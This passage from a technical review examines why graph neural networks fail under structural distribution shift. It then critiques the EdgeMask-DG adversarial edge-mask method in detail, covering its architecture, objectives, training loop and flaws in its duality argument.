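They also report that every correctly classified graph met the theorem's condition for a correct answer. This adds little evidence, because the reference degree $r'$ in the condition can be chosen freely, and with a large $r'$ the condition holds for almost any output with the right sign.

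### Making real graphs more regular

If uneven degrees cause the failure, evening them out should help. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues measured unevenness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the degrees divided by their mean, and is 0 for a regular graph. They lowered it to 80 or 50 per cent of its original value by adding edges between nodes with few neighbours, without removing any. They gave each original edge the value 1 and each added edge the value 0.5 so that the network could tell them apart.

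The star with a hub of feature −2 and four leaves of feature +1 shows how this can work. A network trained on rings misclassifies it, with an output of −1.2. Adding two edges, each joining a different pair of leaves, gives every leaf two neighbours. The coefficient of variation of the degrees falls from 0.75 to 0.33, and the degree-weighted sum of the features rises from −4 to 0. The same network, without retraining, now outputs 0.4, which has the correct sign.

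On the real datasets, they trained all four kinds of GNN on both the original and the more regular graphs. The more regular graphs raised the average score in all 44 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. On Proteins, this lifted all four GNNs above the network without edges, which suggests that its edges do contain useful information. But on Enzymes and D&D, the network without edges still did slightly better than any of the GNNs.

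Adding edges changed the nodes' degrees, but it also shortened the paths between distant nodes, so information could reach more of the graph in a few layers. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that accuracy on Proteins kept rising as they added edges, up to the complete graph, where every node connects to every other. A complete graph is perfectly regular and has the shortest possible paths, so either could explain the increase. Comparing these results with those from adding the same number of edges at random would help separate the two explanations.

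### Changing only the mix of neighbours

Edges are unrelated to the label in the Sum task. In citation graphs they are usually related to it, and a network can fail because the relation between edges and labels changes. Liu and colleagues (2023) isolated this failure with synthetic graphs of three classes, each with 1,000 nodes. The features of each class follow the same normal distribution in every graph. Two nodes of the same class always connect with probability 0.02. Two nodes of different classes connect with probability 0.002 in the test graph, but with a probability between 0.001 and 0.016 in training. A test node therefore has on average 20 neighbours from its own class and 4 from the others, while a training node may average 20 and 32.

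The table gives the accuracy of a graph convolutional network (GCN) on the test graph after plain training and after training with a correction that Liu and colleagues call structural reweighting.

| Connection probability between classes in training | Share of neighbours from own class in training | Plain training | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.006 | 63% | 89.7% | 98.3% |
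| 0.010 | 50% | 57.3% | 93.8% |
| 0.012 | 45% | 48.7% | 90.3% |
| 0.014 | 42% | 41.6% | 87.9% |
| 0.016 | 38% | 36.5% | 85.2% |

Guessing among three classes of equal size gives 33 per cent accuracy, so the network in the last row has learned almost nothing useful. This is surprising at first, because the test graph is the easier one, with 83 per cent of a node's neighbours sharing its class.

A classifier that ignored the edges would do much better. With the feature distributions that Liu and colleagues chose, the best such classifier is about 84 per cent accurate in every domain. A GCN can't learn to ignore the edges, because it has no separate weights for a node's own features, which are only one item in an average over about 50.

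The mismatch between the two graphs may not account for the whole fall. In the training graph of the last row, the average first feature over a node's neighbours is about 0.85, 1.00 or 1.15 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. The classes overlap so much that the network would probably do badly on new nodes from the same graph too. The results cover only the test graph, so they don't separate the loss caused by the shift from the loss caused by uninformative edges in the training graph.

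Structural reweighting changes how much each neighbour counts during training. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that a node of class $i$ connects to a node of class $j$. The method multiplies the message from a class-$j$ node to a class-$i$ node by $B^T_{ij}/B^S_{ij}$, where $T$ marks the target graph and $S$ the source graph. In the last row of the table, this ratio is 1 within a class and 0.002/0.016, or one eighth, between classes. The 32 neighbours from other classes then count as much as 4, which matches the test graph.

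This amounts to an edge mask with a value of 0.125 on every edge between classes. But calculating that value requires knowing how classes connect in the target graph. Liu and colleagues estimated this from the true labels of the 20 per cent of target nodes they used for validation and the network's predictions for the rest. Domain generalisation doesn't allow the use of target labels or predictions on target nodes.

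### The mix of neighbours in real graphs

To measure the same kind of shift in real graphs, Liu and colleagues averaged the following quantity over all pairs of classes:

$$\Delta B_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|B^S_{ij}-B^T_{ij}|}{B^S_{ij}} + \frac{|B^S_{ij}-B^T_{ij}|}{B^T_{ij}}\right)$$

The conditional structure shift score between the ACM and DBLP graphs is 7.43, while the worst synthetic case scores only 2.6. Yet a model trained on ACM with plain training still reached 62.5 per cent on DBLP, and one trained on DBLP reached 64.7 per cent on ACM. A high score doesn't imply a large loss of performance, partly because rare connections can dominate it. If a pair of fields has one link per million pairs of papers in one collection and ten per million in another, it contributes nearly 5 to the average, although such links barely affect any paper's neighbourhood.

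The gain from reweighting is perhaps a better guide to how much the mix of neighbours matters. From ACM to DBLP, reweighting raised the result of plain training from 62.5 to 70.2 per cent. From DBLP to ACM, which has the same score, the gain was only 0.4 points. On the five other citation splits, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.0. In the particle-physics task, reweighting raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points when the number of background collisions changed, and by 0.5 and 1.2 points when the type of particle decay changed, a shift that mostly affects the features.

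The correction clearly succeeded on one of seven citation splits. The mix of neighbours may seldom be the main problem, or the correction may have been inaccurate. It relies on predicted labels for most target nodes, and many of those are wrong where plain training is only 60 per cent accurate. The 2023 method also does not address label shift. Liu and colleagues addressed both kinds of shift in their 2024 method, pairwise alignment.

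### Nodes with unusual neighbourhoods

Neighbourhoods also differ within a single graph. In *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured each node's homophily, the share of its neighbours with the same label. Even in a graph with high homophily overall, a sizeable minority of nodes may have mostly neighbours from other classes. In some other graphs, most nodes connect mainly to other classes and only a minority connect mainly to their own.

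One network may struggle to classify both nodes whose neighbours mostly share their class and nodes whose neighbours mostly don't. Suppose there are two classes with average features $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. A class-1 node with 80 per cent of its neighbours from its own class receives an average of $0.8\mu_1 + 0.2\mu_2$. A class-1 node with only 20 per cent receives $0.2\mu_1 + 0.8\mu_2$, which is also what a class-2 node receives when 80 per cent of its neighbours are from class 2. A network that has learned mostly from nodes with 80 per cent same-class neighbours will therefore put the class-1 node with 20 per cent in class 2.

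Mao and colleagues compared a GCN with two networks that use only a node's own features at prediction time. One was a standard multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the other had learned to imitate a GNN's predictions, which made it a stronger competitor. On two citation graphs with high homophily, both networks beat the GCN on nodes where at most 40 per cent of neighbours shared the node's label, while the GCN won on nodes with high homophily. On two graphs with low homophily, the pattern was largely reversed. In *When Are Graph Neural Networks Better than Structure-Agnostic Methods?*, Gomes et al. similarly found that MLPs can often beat two-layer GNNs when a graph's structure doesn't suit the assumptions built into the GNN.

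Mao and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error for a group of test nodes. The bound rises with the difference in homophily between test and training nodes and with the distance between their neighbourhood averages. When they sorted test nodes into five groups by the sum of these two quantities, the accuracy of five kinds of GNN fell clearly as the sum rose. Homophily difference alone was a weaker predictor, with no clear trend in accuracy across the three groups where the difference was smallest.

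To test this under shift, they then trained the networks only on nodes with the common pattern and had them classify the unusual ones. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. PubMed and Ogbn-Arxiv are citation graphs, and the nodes in Squirrel and Chameleon are Wikipedia pages.

| | PubMed | Ogbn-Arxiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random split | 89.2 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 75.1 |
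| GCN, tested on unusual nodes | 51.0 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| MLP, tested on unusual nodes | 68.4 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 34.8 |
| GCNII, tested on unusual nodes | 67.8 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 41.3 |

Under this severe shift, the GCN lost between 26 and 38 points across the four graphs. On PubMed the edges clearly hurt it, since a network that ignored them did 17 points better. Ignoring the edges made little difference on Ogbn-Arxiv. On the two Wikipedia graphs it lowered the score by 8 or 9 points, so the edges were still useful there.

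The size of the losses calls for some caution, because Mao and colleagues used the true labels to pick test nodes whose neighbours would mislead the network, and few natural shifts are so extreme. The unusual nodes may also be harder to classify from their features, since a paper on the border between two fields probably uses the vocabulary of both and cites both. The comparison lacks an MLP result on a random split, which would show how much of the loss occurs without any edges.

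GCNII, a deeper network, did 17 points better than the GCN on PubMed. Mao and colleagues attribute such gains to distant neighbourhoods, which differ less between the two kinds of node than immediate ones do. But GCNII also feeds each node's original features into every layer, and its PubMed result is almost the same as the MLP's, so easier access to the node's own features could explain the gain equally well. *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs* (2024) compares common components of GNNs and finds that the final linear classification layer, which doesn't handle edges, also tends to reduce accuracy under shift.

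Results also depend heavily on how the graph is split. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) separates training and test nodes by their popularity, by their location in the network, or by how densely connected their surroundings are. On one of its datasets, the score with plain training fell from 95.8 to 87.6 per cent under the popularity split, from 94.6 to 91.3 under the density split, and from 93.7 to 64.7 under the location split. Different regions of a network often cover different subjects, so the drop under the location split may be due as much to changes in features and labels as to changes in the edges.

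### Three diagnoses and what deleting edges would do

These experiments fit more than one explanation of why GNNs fail. A network may have learned to use particular spurious edges, it may rely too much on edges in general, or the mix of neighbours associated with each class may have changed. Deleting edges during training should have different effects depending on which explanation is correct.

If particular spurious edges cause the failure, removing them should raise accuracy in a new domain, while removing the same number of edges at random should have little effect on accuracy or lower it by removing useful ones. The experiments above don't test this because they change whole graphs rather than single edges. The evidence comes mainly from tests that plant a misleading pattern in the training graphs, where the experimenter knows which edges are spurious.

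Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that networks in the Sum task relied too much on edges in general. If this is the problem, even random edge deletion during training might help, because it changes the degrees at each step, and a rule that works for only one pattern of degrees can't fit them all. If every node has ten neighbours and each edge survives with probability 0.5, a node keeps 5 neighbours on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. But deletion also makes the degrees of a regular graph less even, which is the opposite of the change that improved all 44 results on real data. Random deletion may therefore help by adding variety during training, but do harm if the graph is changed permanently.

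A change in the mix of neighbours' classes is the hardest structural difference to repair. Deleting edges at random doesn't alter the mix on average. If a node has 20 neighbours from its own class and 32 from others, removing half of them leaves about 10 and 16, so the share from its own class is still 38 per cent. Selective deletion can change the share, but whether it should rise or fall depends on the target graph. In the synthetic graphs of Liu and colleagues, the repair was to weaken edges between classes. If the target had contained more edges between classes than the source, the same change would have made the mismatch worse.

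An adversarial mask could easily change the training graph in the wrong direction here, because when homophily is high, the most harmful deletions are often of edges within a class. Deleting these edges lowers the training graph's homophily, which helps prepare the network for domains with lower homophily but is poor preparation for the test graph of Liu and colleagues, where homophily was higher than in most of the training graphs. A severe enough mask might still help by teaching the network to rely on each node's own features, if its architecture allows that. In the synthetic graphs, this would give up to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.5 per cent for plain training in the worst case and 94 per cent for reweighting when half of the neighbours came from other classes.

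The method of Wu, Yan and colleagues edits edges during training to imitate new domains, without using the target, and its results are mixed. In tests by Mao and colleagues, it raised the GCN's accuracy on unusual nodes from 51.0 to 65.4 per cent on PubMed and from 32.1 to 40.9 per cent on Squirrel, but did slightly worse than plain training on Ogbn-Arxiv. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it raised accuracy in the worst synthetic case from 36.5 to 57.4 per cent, but lowered it from 62.5 to 40.9 per cent when the network moved from ACM to DBLP. Editing edges can evidently help when the mix of neighbours changes, although theory doesn't guarantee it, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy.

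The diagnoses also lead to different explanations for weak results on Facebook-100. Bhattacharya and Manwani blame uninformative features for their method's results there. Mao and colleagues report that homophily differs by 0.36 on average between the training and test sets, and suggest this as the main reason earlier methods gained only 0.12 per cent. One way to compare the explanations would be to test a neural network that ignores edges on new nodes from the training graphs. If it does badly, the features are weak. If it does well both there and on the test graphs, the changed edges are the more likely cause.

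Wu, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *GraphMETRO*, argue that real shifts combine several changes and that the combination differs between nodes. In a social network, for instance, some users become less active while others gain connections. Their method trains a separate expert network for each of several artificial changes, such as adding noise to the features or randomly removing edges, and another network weights the experts for each node. If they are right, deleting edges could improve predictions for some nodes in a new domain and worsen them for others.

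## How an adversarial edge mask is trained

In EdgeMask-DG, Bhattacharya and Manwani train a task network to classify the nodes and a mask network to give every edge a value from 0 to 1. Unlike random deletion, the mask network can treat edges differently, and unlike a fixed rule, it doesn't require someone to guess in advance which edges will cause trouble. The two networks train in turns on the same source graphs, the task network to lower the classification loss under the current mask and the mask network to raise it. Bhattacharya and Manwani hypothesize that a classifier trained against such masks will rely on patterns that also hold in graphs it has never seen. A second version, EdgeMask-DG*, first adds edges between nodes with similar features.

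### From features to mask values

For an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ with feature vectors $\mathbf{x}_u$ and $\mathbf{x}_v$, the mask network computes

$$\mathbf{z}_u = \text{ReLU}(p(\mathbf{x}_u)), \qquad \mathbf{z}_v = \text{ReLU}(p(\mathbf{x}_v)), \qquad s_{uv} = \text{sigmoid}\big(g([\mathbf{z}_u, \mathbf{z}_v])\big)$$

The layer $p$ compresses each feature vector to 128 numbers. The square brackets denote joining the two vectors end to end, and $g$ is a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. On the citation graphs, where each paper has 6,775 features, the mask network has about 880,000 weights, roughly a quarter as many as the task network.

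The sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the mask network weakens edges without fully deleting them. Networks usually start with small random weights, which make the mask values close to 0.5 for every edge. The values then spread out during training.

The mask value also depends on the order of the two vectors. Software for graph networks usually stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, so the message from a databases paper to a networking paper could have a mask value of 0.9 while the message in the other direction has 0.2.

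### Messages under a mask

The task network is a graph attention network. Each layer has eight attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights that work in parallel. For the message from $v$ to $u$, one head computes the score

$$e_{uv} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a} \cdot [\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_u,\ \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_v,\ w\,s_{uv}]\big)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_u$ is the current representation of node $u$, and $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{a}$ and $w$ are learned weights. (LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.) A softmax then turns the scores around $u$ into attention weights $\alpha_{uv}$ that add up to 1. The message itself is $s_{uv}\,\alpha_{uv}\,\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_v$, and node $u$ adds up the messages it receives. The mask value therefore enters twice, once in the attention score and once as a multiplier on the message.

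The multiplier is easiest to follow when the attention is held fixed. Suppose a databases paper has three neighbours, and each vector again records the words "query" and "packet". One neighbour uses both words equally, one uses only "query" and one uses only "packet".

| Neighbour's vector | Attention | Mask | Attention × mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
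| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The mask changes the pooled vector from (0.55, 0.45), which points slightly towards databases, to (0.255, 0.385), which points towards networking. It does this mainly by weakening the edge to the only neighbour that is clearly about databases.

The masked weights add up to 0.64, and the method doesn't rescale them to 1. Rescaling would give larger weights of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25 and a larger pooled vector of (0.40, 0.60), but the answer would be the same. Without rescaling, a mask changes how much a node receives in total as well as the proportions of what it receives.

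This also makes setting a mask value to 0 different from deleting the edge. If we deleted the edge to the databases neighbour before computing attention, its 0.3 would be redistributed to the other two neighbours, raising their weights from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.71 and 0.29. With a mask value of 0 and the same attention, their weights stay at 0.5 and 0.2, and the 0.3 is not redistributed.

Bhattacharya and Manwani expect edges with low mask values to receive less attention as well. That depends on the sign of the learned weight on $s_{uv}$. The task network learns this weight to lower its loss, so it might give more attention to weakened edges and undo part of the mask. The multiplier limits this effect because attention never exceeds 1, so a neighbour with a mask value of 0.1 can't have a weight above 0.1.

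It's less clear what happens to a node's own features. In the paper's description of ordinary graph attention, each node attends to itself as well as its neighbours, but the masked version sums over neighbours only. If nodes send no message to themselves, a mask close to 0 everywhere would leave them all with almost the same representation, and the classifier could only guess. If they do send one and it isn't masked, the classifier could still use the words in the abstract of the paper each node represents.

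The software also gives reason to doubt that the mask was applied as described. Bhattacharya and Manwani used PyTorch Geometric, whose standard attention layer (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gat_conv*) uses edge values only in the attention score and doesn't multiply the message by them. The method as described therefore needs a modified layer, but the paper doesn't mention one. Its pseudocode passes the mask in as "edge_attr", the standard layer's name for edge values, and its analysis of running time refers to the standard layer by name.

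With the standard layer, the adversary would be much weaker, because the attention weights would still add up to 1 and the mask could only move attention from one neighbour to another. Giving every edge the same low value would change almost nothing. The task network could also learn a weight of zero on the mask value, which would remove the mask's effect and reduce the method to ordinary training of a graph attention network.

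The standard layer also adds an edge from each node to itself and by default gives it the mean value of the node's incoming edges, which is 0.6 in the example. If a modified layer kept that default and multiplied messages by the mask, weakening the messages from a node's neighbours would also weaken the node's own features.

### Two objectives

The task network's weights $\theta$ minimise the classification loss averaged over the source graphs:

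$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{cls}(f_\theta(\mathbf{X}, \mathcal{G}, \mathbf{s}), \mathbf{Y})\big]$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is a source graph, $\mathbf{s}$ is the list of its mask values and $f_\theta$ is the task network. The mask network's weights $\phi$ minimise

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}(\mathbf{s})\big]$$

The minus sign makes the mask network raise the loss that the task network lowers. The other term is $\lambda$ times the mean mask value, with $\lambda = 0.001$ on the citation graphs.

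Suppose the classifier multiplies the pooled vector by 10 and applies a softmax to get the probabilities of databases and networking. Without a mask, the probability that the databases paper is about databases is 0.73, and the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is 0.31. With the mask, the probability falls to 0.21 and the loss rises to 1.54. If this node were the whole graph, the mask network's objective would fall from −0.312 with every mask value at 1 to −1.540 with the mask in the table. Nearly all of that change comes from the loss, and the drop in the mean mask value from 1 to 0.6 contributes only 0.0004.

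The lowest objective comes from mask values of 0, 0 and 1. This mask removes the databases and mixed neighbours and keeps the networking neighbour at full strength, which gives a pooled vector of (0, 0.2) and a loss of 2.13. The mixed neighbour supports both classes equally, so its mask value has no effect on the loss, and only the $\lambda$ term pushes it to 0. That term adds at most 0.001 to the objective, while a classifier that guesses evenly among five research areas has a loss of 1.61. With such a small $\lambda$, the term matters only for edges that make almost no difference to the loss.

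Lower mask values reduce the objective, so the $\lambda$ term encourages the mask network to weaken edges. The paper's two explanations of the term don't quite agree. Next to the equation, Bhattacharya and Manwani write that it prevents a dense, uninformative mask, which fits if "dense" means that most values are near 1. When they discuss experiments with different values of $\lambda$, they write that it stops the mask network "from simply masking a large number of edges", but in the equation the term encourages the network to do this.

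A limit on deletion would need a penalty that grows as more edges are dropped. *Adversarial Graph Augmentation to Improve Graph Contrastive Learning* (Suresh, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses such a penalty. A network learns without labels to match each graph to a copy with some edges missing, while an adversary learns which edges to drop to make the match harder. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 reduced the share of edges dropped from about 80 per cent to less than 10 per cent. In EdgeMask-DG, by contrast, a larger $\lambda$ should weaken edges more.

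The mask network may still keep some edges, because misleading neighbours can raise the loss more than missing ones. In the example, mask values of 0 on all three edges give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, well below the 2.13 from keeping the networking neighbour. But a graph where nearly all neighbours share a label has few misleading edges. The most harmful mask may then be close to 0 everywhere, and the task network would train with very little information from neighbours.

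### The training loop

Training on the citation graphs takes 200 epochs. In each epoch, the following steps run on every source graph in turn:

1. The mask network computes a value for every edge.
2. The task network takes five gradient steps to lower the classification loss, treating the mask as a list of fixed numbers.
3. The mask network takes one gradient step on its own objective while the task network's weights stay fixed. The gradient passes back through the task network to the mask values, and from them to the mask network's weights.

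The pseudocode recomputes the mask before each of the five task steps, but the mask network doesn't change between them, so all five use the same mask. With two source graphs, training takes 2,000 task steps and 400 mask steps in total. Both networks use a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

The task network adapts to each mask for several steps before the mask changes slightly. The masks used in training are harmful, but probably far from the worst possible for the classifier at that moment. Finding the worst mask would take many updates to the mask for every update to the task network. The mathematical argument for the method depends partly on how well this search has converged.

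EdgeMask-DG removes edges during training through dropout in the task network as well as through the adversarial mask. At each training step, dropout randomly sets 60 per cent of each head's attention weights to zero, which removes the corresponding messages, and scales up the rest to compensate. A fair test of the mask would therefore need to compare EdgeMask-DG with the same attention network and dropout but no mask.

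The paper's main text describes a task network with two layers, but its appendix describes one with four. With four layers, information can travel further but crosses more masked edges. If each edge has a mask value of 0.5, a message keeps a quarter of its strength after two edges and a sixteenth after four, not counting the effect of attention.

### What the mask network can distinguish

The mask network's only inputs are the features of an edge's two endpoints. It isn't given the domain, the number of neighbours of each endpoint or any information about nearby edges. So two edges with the same pair of feature vectors, in the same order, get the same mask value wherever they occur.

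This makes the mask network poorly suited to failures caused by uneven degrees. In the five-node star from the proofs, every edge joins a hub with feature −2 to a leaf with feature +1. The mask network must therefore give the same value to all four messages that reach the hub, and can't remove two of them while keeping the others. In the triangle with features −2, 1.5 and 1.5, it could single out the edge whose deletion corrected the classifier, because only that edge joins two nodes with feature 1.5. But it would also weaken every other edge between nodes with that feature, in every source graph.

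Other adversarial methods also use the graph's structure to score edges. *ADEdgeDrop* (2024) computes its scores on a line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node and two of these nodes connect if the original edges share an endpoint. Suresh and colleagues run a separate GNN on the graph and score each edge from its endpoints' representations, which also depend on the endpoints' neighbours. With either method, two edges with identical endpoint features can get different scores if their surroundings differ.

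The missing domain input matters more for the method's purpose. Suppose that links between database and networking papers help classification in the ACM collection but mislead it in DBLP. To raise the loss as much as possible, the mask network would have to give these links a low value in ACM and a high one in DBLP, but it has no input identifying the collection an edge belongs to. It could infer the collection from the vocabulary if the two use different words, but under the fixed-features assumption the features contain no information about the domain.

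The objectives average the loss over the source graphs without comparing domains, whereas the method of Wu, Yan and colleagues also penalises differences in loss between its simulated domains. Differences between the source graphs are the best evidence in the training data about which edges are spurious, but EdgeMask-DG doesn't use them directly. Its mask weakens edges that help the classifier, whether or not they would also help in a new domain. If the stable edges are the most useful ones, an effective mask network would weaken them first.

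Two abstracts rarely have the same counts for all 6,775 words, so a paper's feature vector almost identifies it. With enough training, the mask network could therefore learn a nearly separate value for each edge. The labels and the graph structure aren't inputs to the network, but they also influence its weights through the loss.

Because the mask network uses only endpoint features, it can calculate mask values for a new graph without labels or further training.

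### Adding edges before weakening them

A mask can only take information away, and papers in the citation collections have only about three edges each. EdgeMask-DG* therefore builds an enriched graph before it applies the mask. It keeps the original edges and uses two methods to add new ones based on the nodes' features.

One method connects each node to its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which compares the mix of words in two abstracts regardless of how long the abstracts are. A paper with vector (2, 0) has a similarity of 1 with a paper with vector (1, 0), 0.71 with one with (1, 1) and 0 with one with (0, 1).

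The other method is spectral clustering. It starts from a matrix $\mathbf{S}$ that contains the similarity of every pair of nodes, for example

$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\|^2}{2\zeta^2}\right)$$

where $\zeta$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. From this it calculates the matrix $\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{I} - \mathbf{D}^{-1/2}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{D}^{-1/2}$, where $\mathbf{D}$ is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of $\mathbf{S}$. The eigenvectors of $\mathbf{L}$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each node a new set of coordinates, in which groups of similar nodes lie close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm then divides the nodes into groups, 100 of them for each citation graph, and the method connects every pair of nodes in the same group. Two papers with few words in common can end up in the same group if a chain of similar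 papers links them.

The method computes all these edges once, then uses a random tenth of each kind during training. The mask network assigns a value to every edge in the combined graph. Edges carry no label showing whether they are original or added, whereas they do in the experiments of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues. The mask network could often distinguish the two anyway, since the added edges join papers with similar words.

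Chen and colleagues had earlier added edges by clustering node features. Under the fixed-features assumption, these edges should carry over better than citations, which may be sparse, noisy or specific to one collection. Bhattacharya and Manwani use two kinds of added edge because nearest-neighbour edges link individual papers that are very similar, while cluster edges let information spread through a whole subject area.

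The method adds edges before weakening any so that it has more useful connections to find. Some of the added edges will be bad, so the mask then prunes both the original edges and the new ones. According to the paper, the edges left after pruning are those that make the loss most stable across the source domains.

The mask network's objective doesn't support that last claim, because it rewards keeping edges that raise the loss. In the worked example, the mask kept the misleading neighbour and removed the helpful one. A more plausible benefit is redundancy. If a databases paper has five databases neighbours instead of two, the classifier can lose some of their messages and still classify the paper correctly. The benefit would be smaller if all five neighbours used similar words, since the mask network would probably weaken them together.

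The size of the enriched graph is also unclear. Dividing the 9,360 ACM papers into 100 equal groups gives about 433,000 pairs, and a tenth of these would add 43,000 edges to the original 15,602, more than tripling the total. Unequal groups would add even more, and the nearest-neighbour step would add roughly another 9,000. Yet the paper reports that enrichment increases the number of edges in the citation graphs by only 58.7 per cent on average, about what the nearest-neighbour edges would add alone. Its pseudocode, however, includes the cluster edges and leaves out the nearest-neighbour ones. The experiments may have used different settings from those in the text.

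### Which mask a test graph receives

After training, the procedure outputs only the task network. But the task network needs a mask value for every edge, and Bhattacharya and Manwani don't specify which values to use on a test graph. The obvious choices are to set them all to 1, or to keep the mask network and use it to compute them.

Setting all mask values to 1 at test time means the mask is used only in training. This gives the correct answer in the worked example, but it also changes the size of the messages. If mask values average 0.6 in training, the sums in each layer become about 1.7 times as large at test time, and about 2.8 times as large after two layers, ignoring the nonlinear functions. Dropout avoids this by rescaling the values it keeps during training, but the mask has no such correction. A simple alternative would be to give every test edge the average mask value from training.

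Using the mask network at test time keeps conditions closer to those in training. But its mask values are meant to cause errors, and in the worked example they change a correct answer to a wrong one. A task network trained against such masks might still answer correctly, but it would have to do so on a new graph with the most useful edges weakened. The paper says that edges with low mask values contribute almost nothing to a node's final representation, which could apply to testing as well or only to training.

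The paper also doesn't specify whether to add the extra edges to a test graph. Domain generalisation would allow this, because it requires only the test graph's features and no further training, but it would require clustering every new graph before making any predictions on it. Without the extra edges, nodes would have fewer neighbours than in training, and possibly a different kind, since a larger share of the edges would be citations rather than links between papers with similar abstracts.

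These choices affect what the method's benchmark scores mean. If test graphs include the extra edges, some of any improvement could come from better neighbourhoods at test time rather than from a more robust classifier. If the mask network also runs on the test graphs, the scores measure both networks together. The published record of Bhattacharya and Manwani links to an anonymised code repository, and the evaluation script would show which choices they made. Testing the same trained classifier with and without the extra edges, and with each choice of mask, would show how much its accuracy depends on the edges and the mask.

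## What the mathematics of the mask game does and does not guarantee

Bhattacharya and Manwani justify their method through robust optimisation, which looks for a solution that does well in the worst of a given set of cases. Here each case is a mask on a source graph. A low worst-case loss would guarantee a low loss for every mask in the set, but not for graphs that no mask can produce. The training procedure also doesn't calculate the worst case exactly.

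### A worst case with a budget

Let $\ell(\theta, \mathbf{s})$ be the classification loss, averaged over the nodes of a graph with $m$ edges, for a task network with weights $\theta$ under the mask $\mathbf{s}$. The worst-case loss is

$$P(\theta) = \max_{\mathbf{s} \in [0,1]^m} \ell(\theta, \mathbf{s}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_e s_e \leq \rho$$

and robust training looks for the $\theta$ that makes $P(\theta)$ as small as possible.

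The budget $\rho$ limits how much of the graph may remain, whereas a budget in research on attacks normally limits how many edges the attacker may change. With $\rho = 0.3$, the adversary must remove at least 70 per cent of the total edge weight and may remove all of it. The original graph has a mean mask value of 1, so the budget excludes it unless $\rho = 1$.

The training procedure uses a penalty instead of a budget. The penalised version of the problem is

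$$D_\lambda(\theta) = \max_{\mathbf{s} \in [0,1]^m} \Big[\ell(\theta, \mathbf{s}) - \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_e s_e - \rho\Big)\Big]$$

For any mask within the budget, the inner bracket is zero or negative, so subtracting $\lambda$ times it can't lower the total. Therefore $P(\theta) \leq D_\lambda(\theta)$ for every $\lambda \geq 0$, which is called weak duality. If training could make $D_\lambda(\theta)$ small, the worst-case loss within the budget would be small too.

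Strong duality would mean that the two values are equal for the best choice of $\lambda$. The usual condition for this is that the loss is concave in the mask, so that the loss at a mask halfway between two others is at least the average of their losses. Graph networks generally don't meet this condition. In a single layer with fixed attention, for instance, the class scores are linear in the mask values and the cross-entropy loss is convex in the scores, so the loss is convex in the mask.

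Suppose a graph has one edge, the loss is $s^2$ and the budget is 0.5. The worst loss within the budget is 0.25, at $s = 0.5$. The lowest penalised value, at $\lambda = 1$, is 0.5, twice the true worst loss. The penalised adversary switches from $s = 1$ to $s = 0$ as $\lambda$ passes 1, so it never chooses $s = 0.5$.

Bhattacharya and Manwani acknowledge that they have only weak duality, but they print the penalty with the wrong sign, adding $\lambda(\text{mean}(\mathbf{s}) - \rho)$ instead of subtracting it, so the result is not an upper bound on the worst loss within the budget. For example, if the only edge is useful and the loss is $1 - s$, the worst loss within a budget of 0.5 is 1, but the printed expression gives 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$. Their proof switches between the two signs and still contains the remark "This seems off for maximization." The algorithm and a later part of the appendix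 use the correct sign, so the mistake affects the written argument and not the experiments.

### What training calculates

Using $D_\lambda(\theta)$ as an upper bound on the true worst case $P(\theta)$ requires calculating a maximum over all possible masks. EdgeMask-DG takes only one mask step per graph in each epoch, so it may find a much milder mask than the worst one. The penalised loss under that mask is at most $D_\lambda(\theta)$, but it could still be lower than $P(\theta)$. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the worst case is low.

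The experiments fix $\lambda$ and never set $\rho$. An exact solution of the penalised problem would still be the most harmful of all masks that keep no more edge weight than it does. The penalty therefore implies a budget, but its size isn't known in advance. Bhattacharya and Manwani mention that one could adjust $\lambda$ during training to steer the mean mask value towards a chosen $\rho$, but for simplicity they don't.

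On the citation graphs, where $\lambda = 0.001$, the budget has little effect, because the best penalised mask causes a loss within 0.001 of the highest that any mask can cause.

### Which edges the worst mask keeps

A small change to any single mask value can't improve the adversary's result if the mask is already the best one. Raising $s_e$ slightly changes the loss at the rate $\partial \ell / \partial s_e$ and the penalty at the rate $\lambda/m$. This gives the conditions in Lemma 4.1 of Bhattacharya and Manwani:

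- If $s_e = 1$, the value can only fall, so $\partial \ell / \partial s_e \geq \lambda/m$.
- If $s_e = 0$, it can only rise, so $\partial \ell / \partial s_e \leq \lambda/m$.
- If $s_e$ lies in between, it can move either way, so $\partial \ell / \partial s_e = \lambda/m$.

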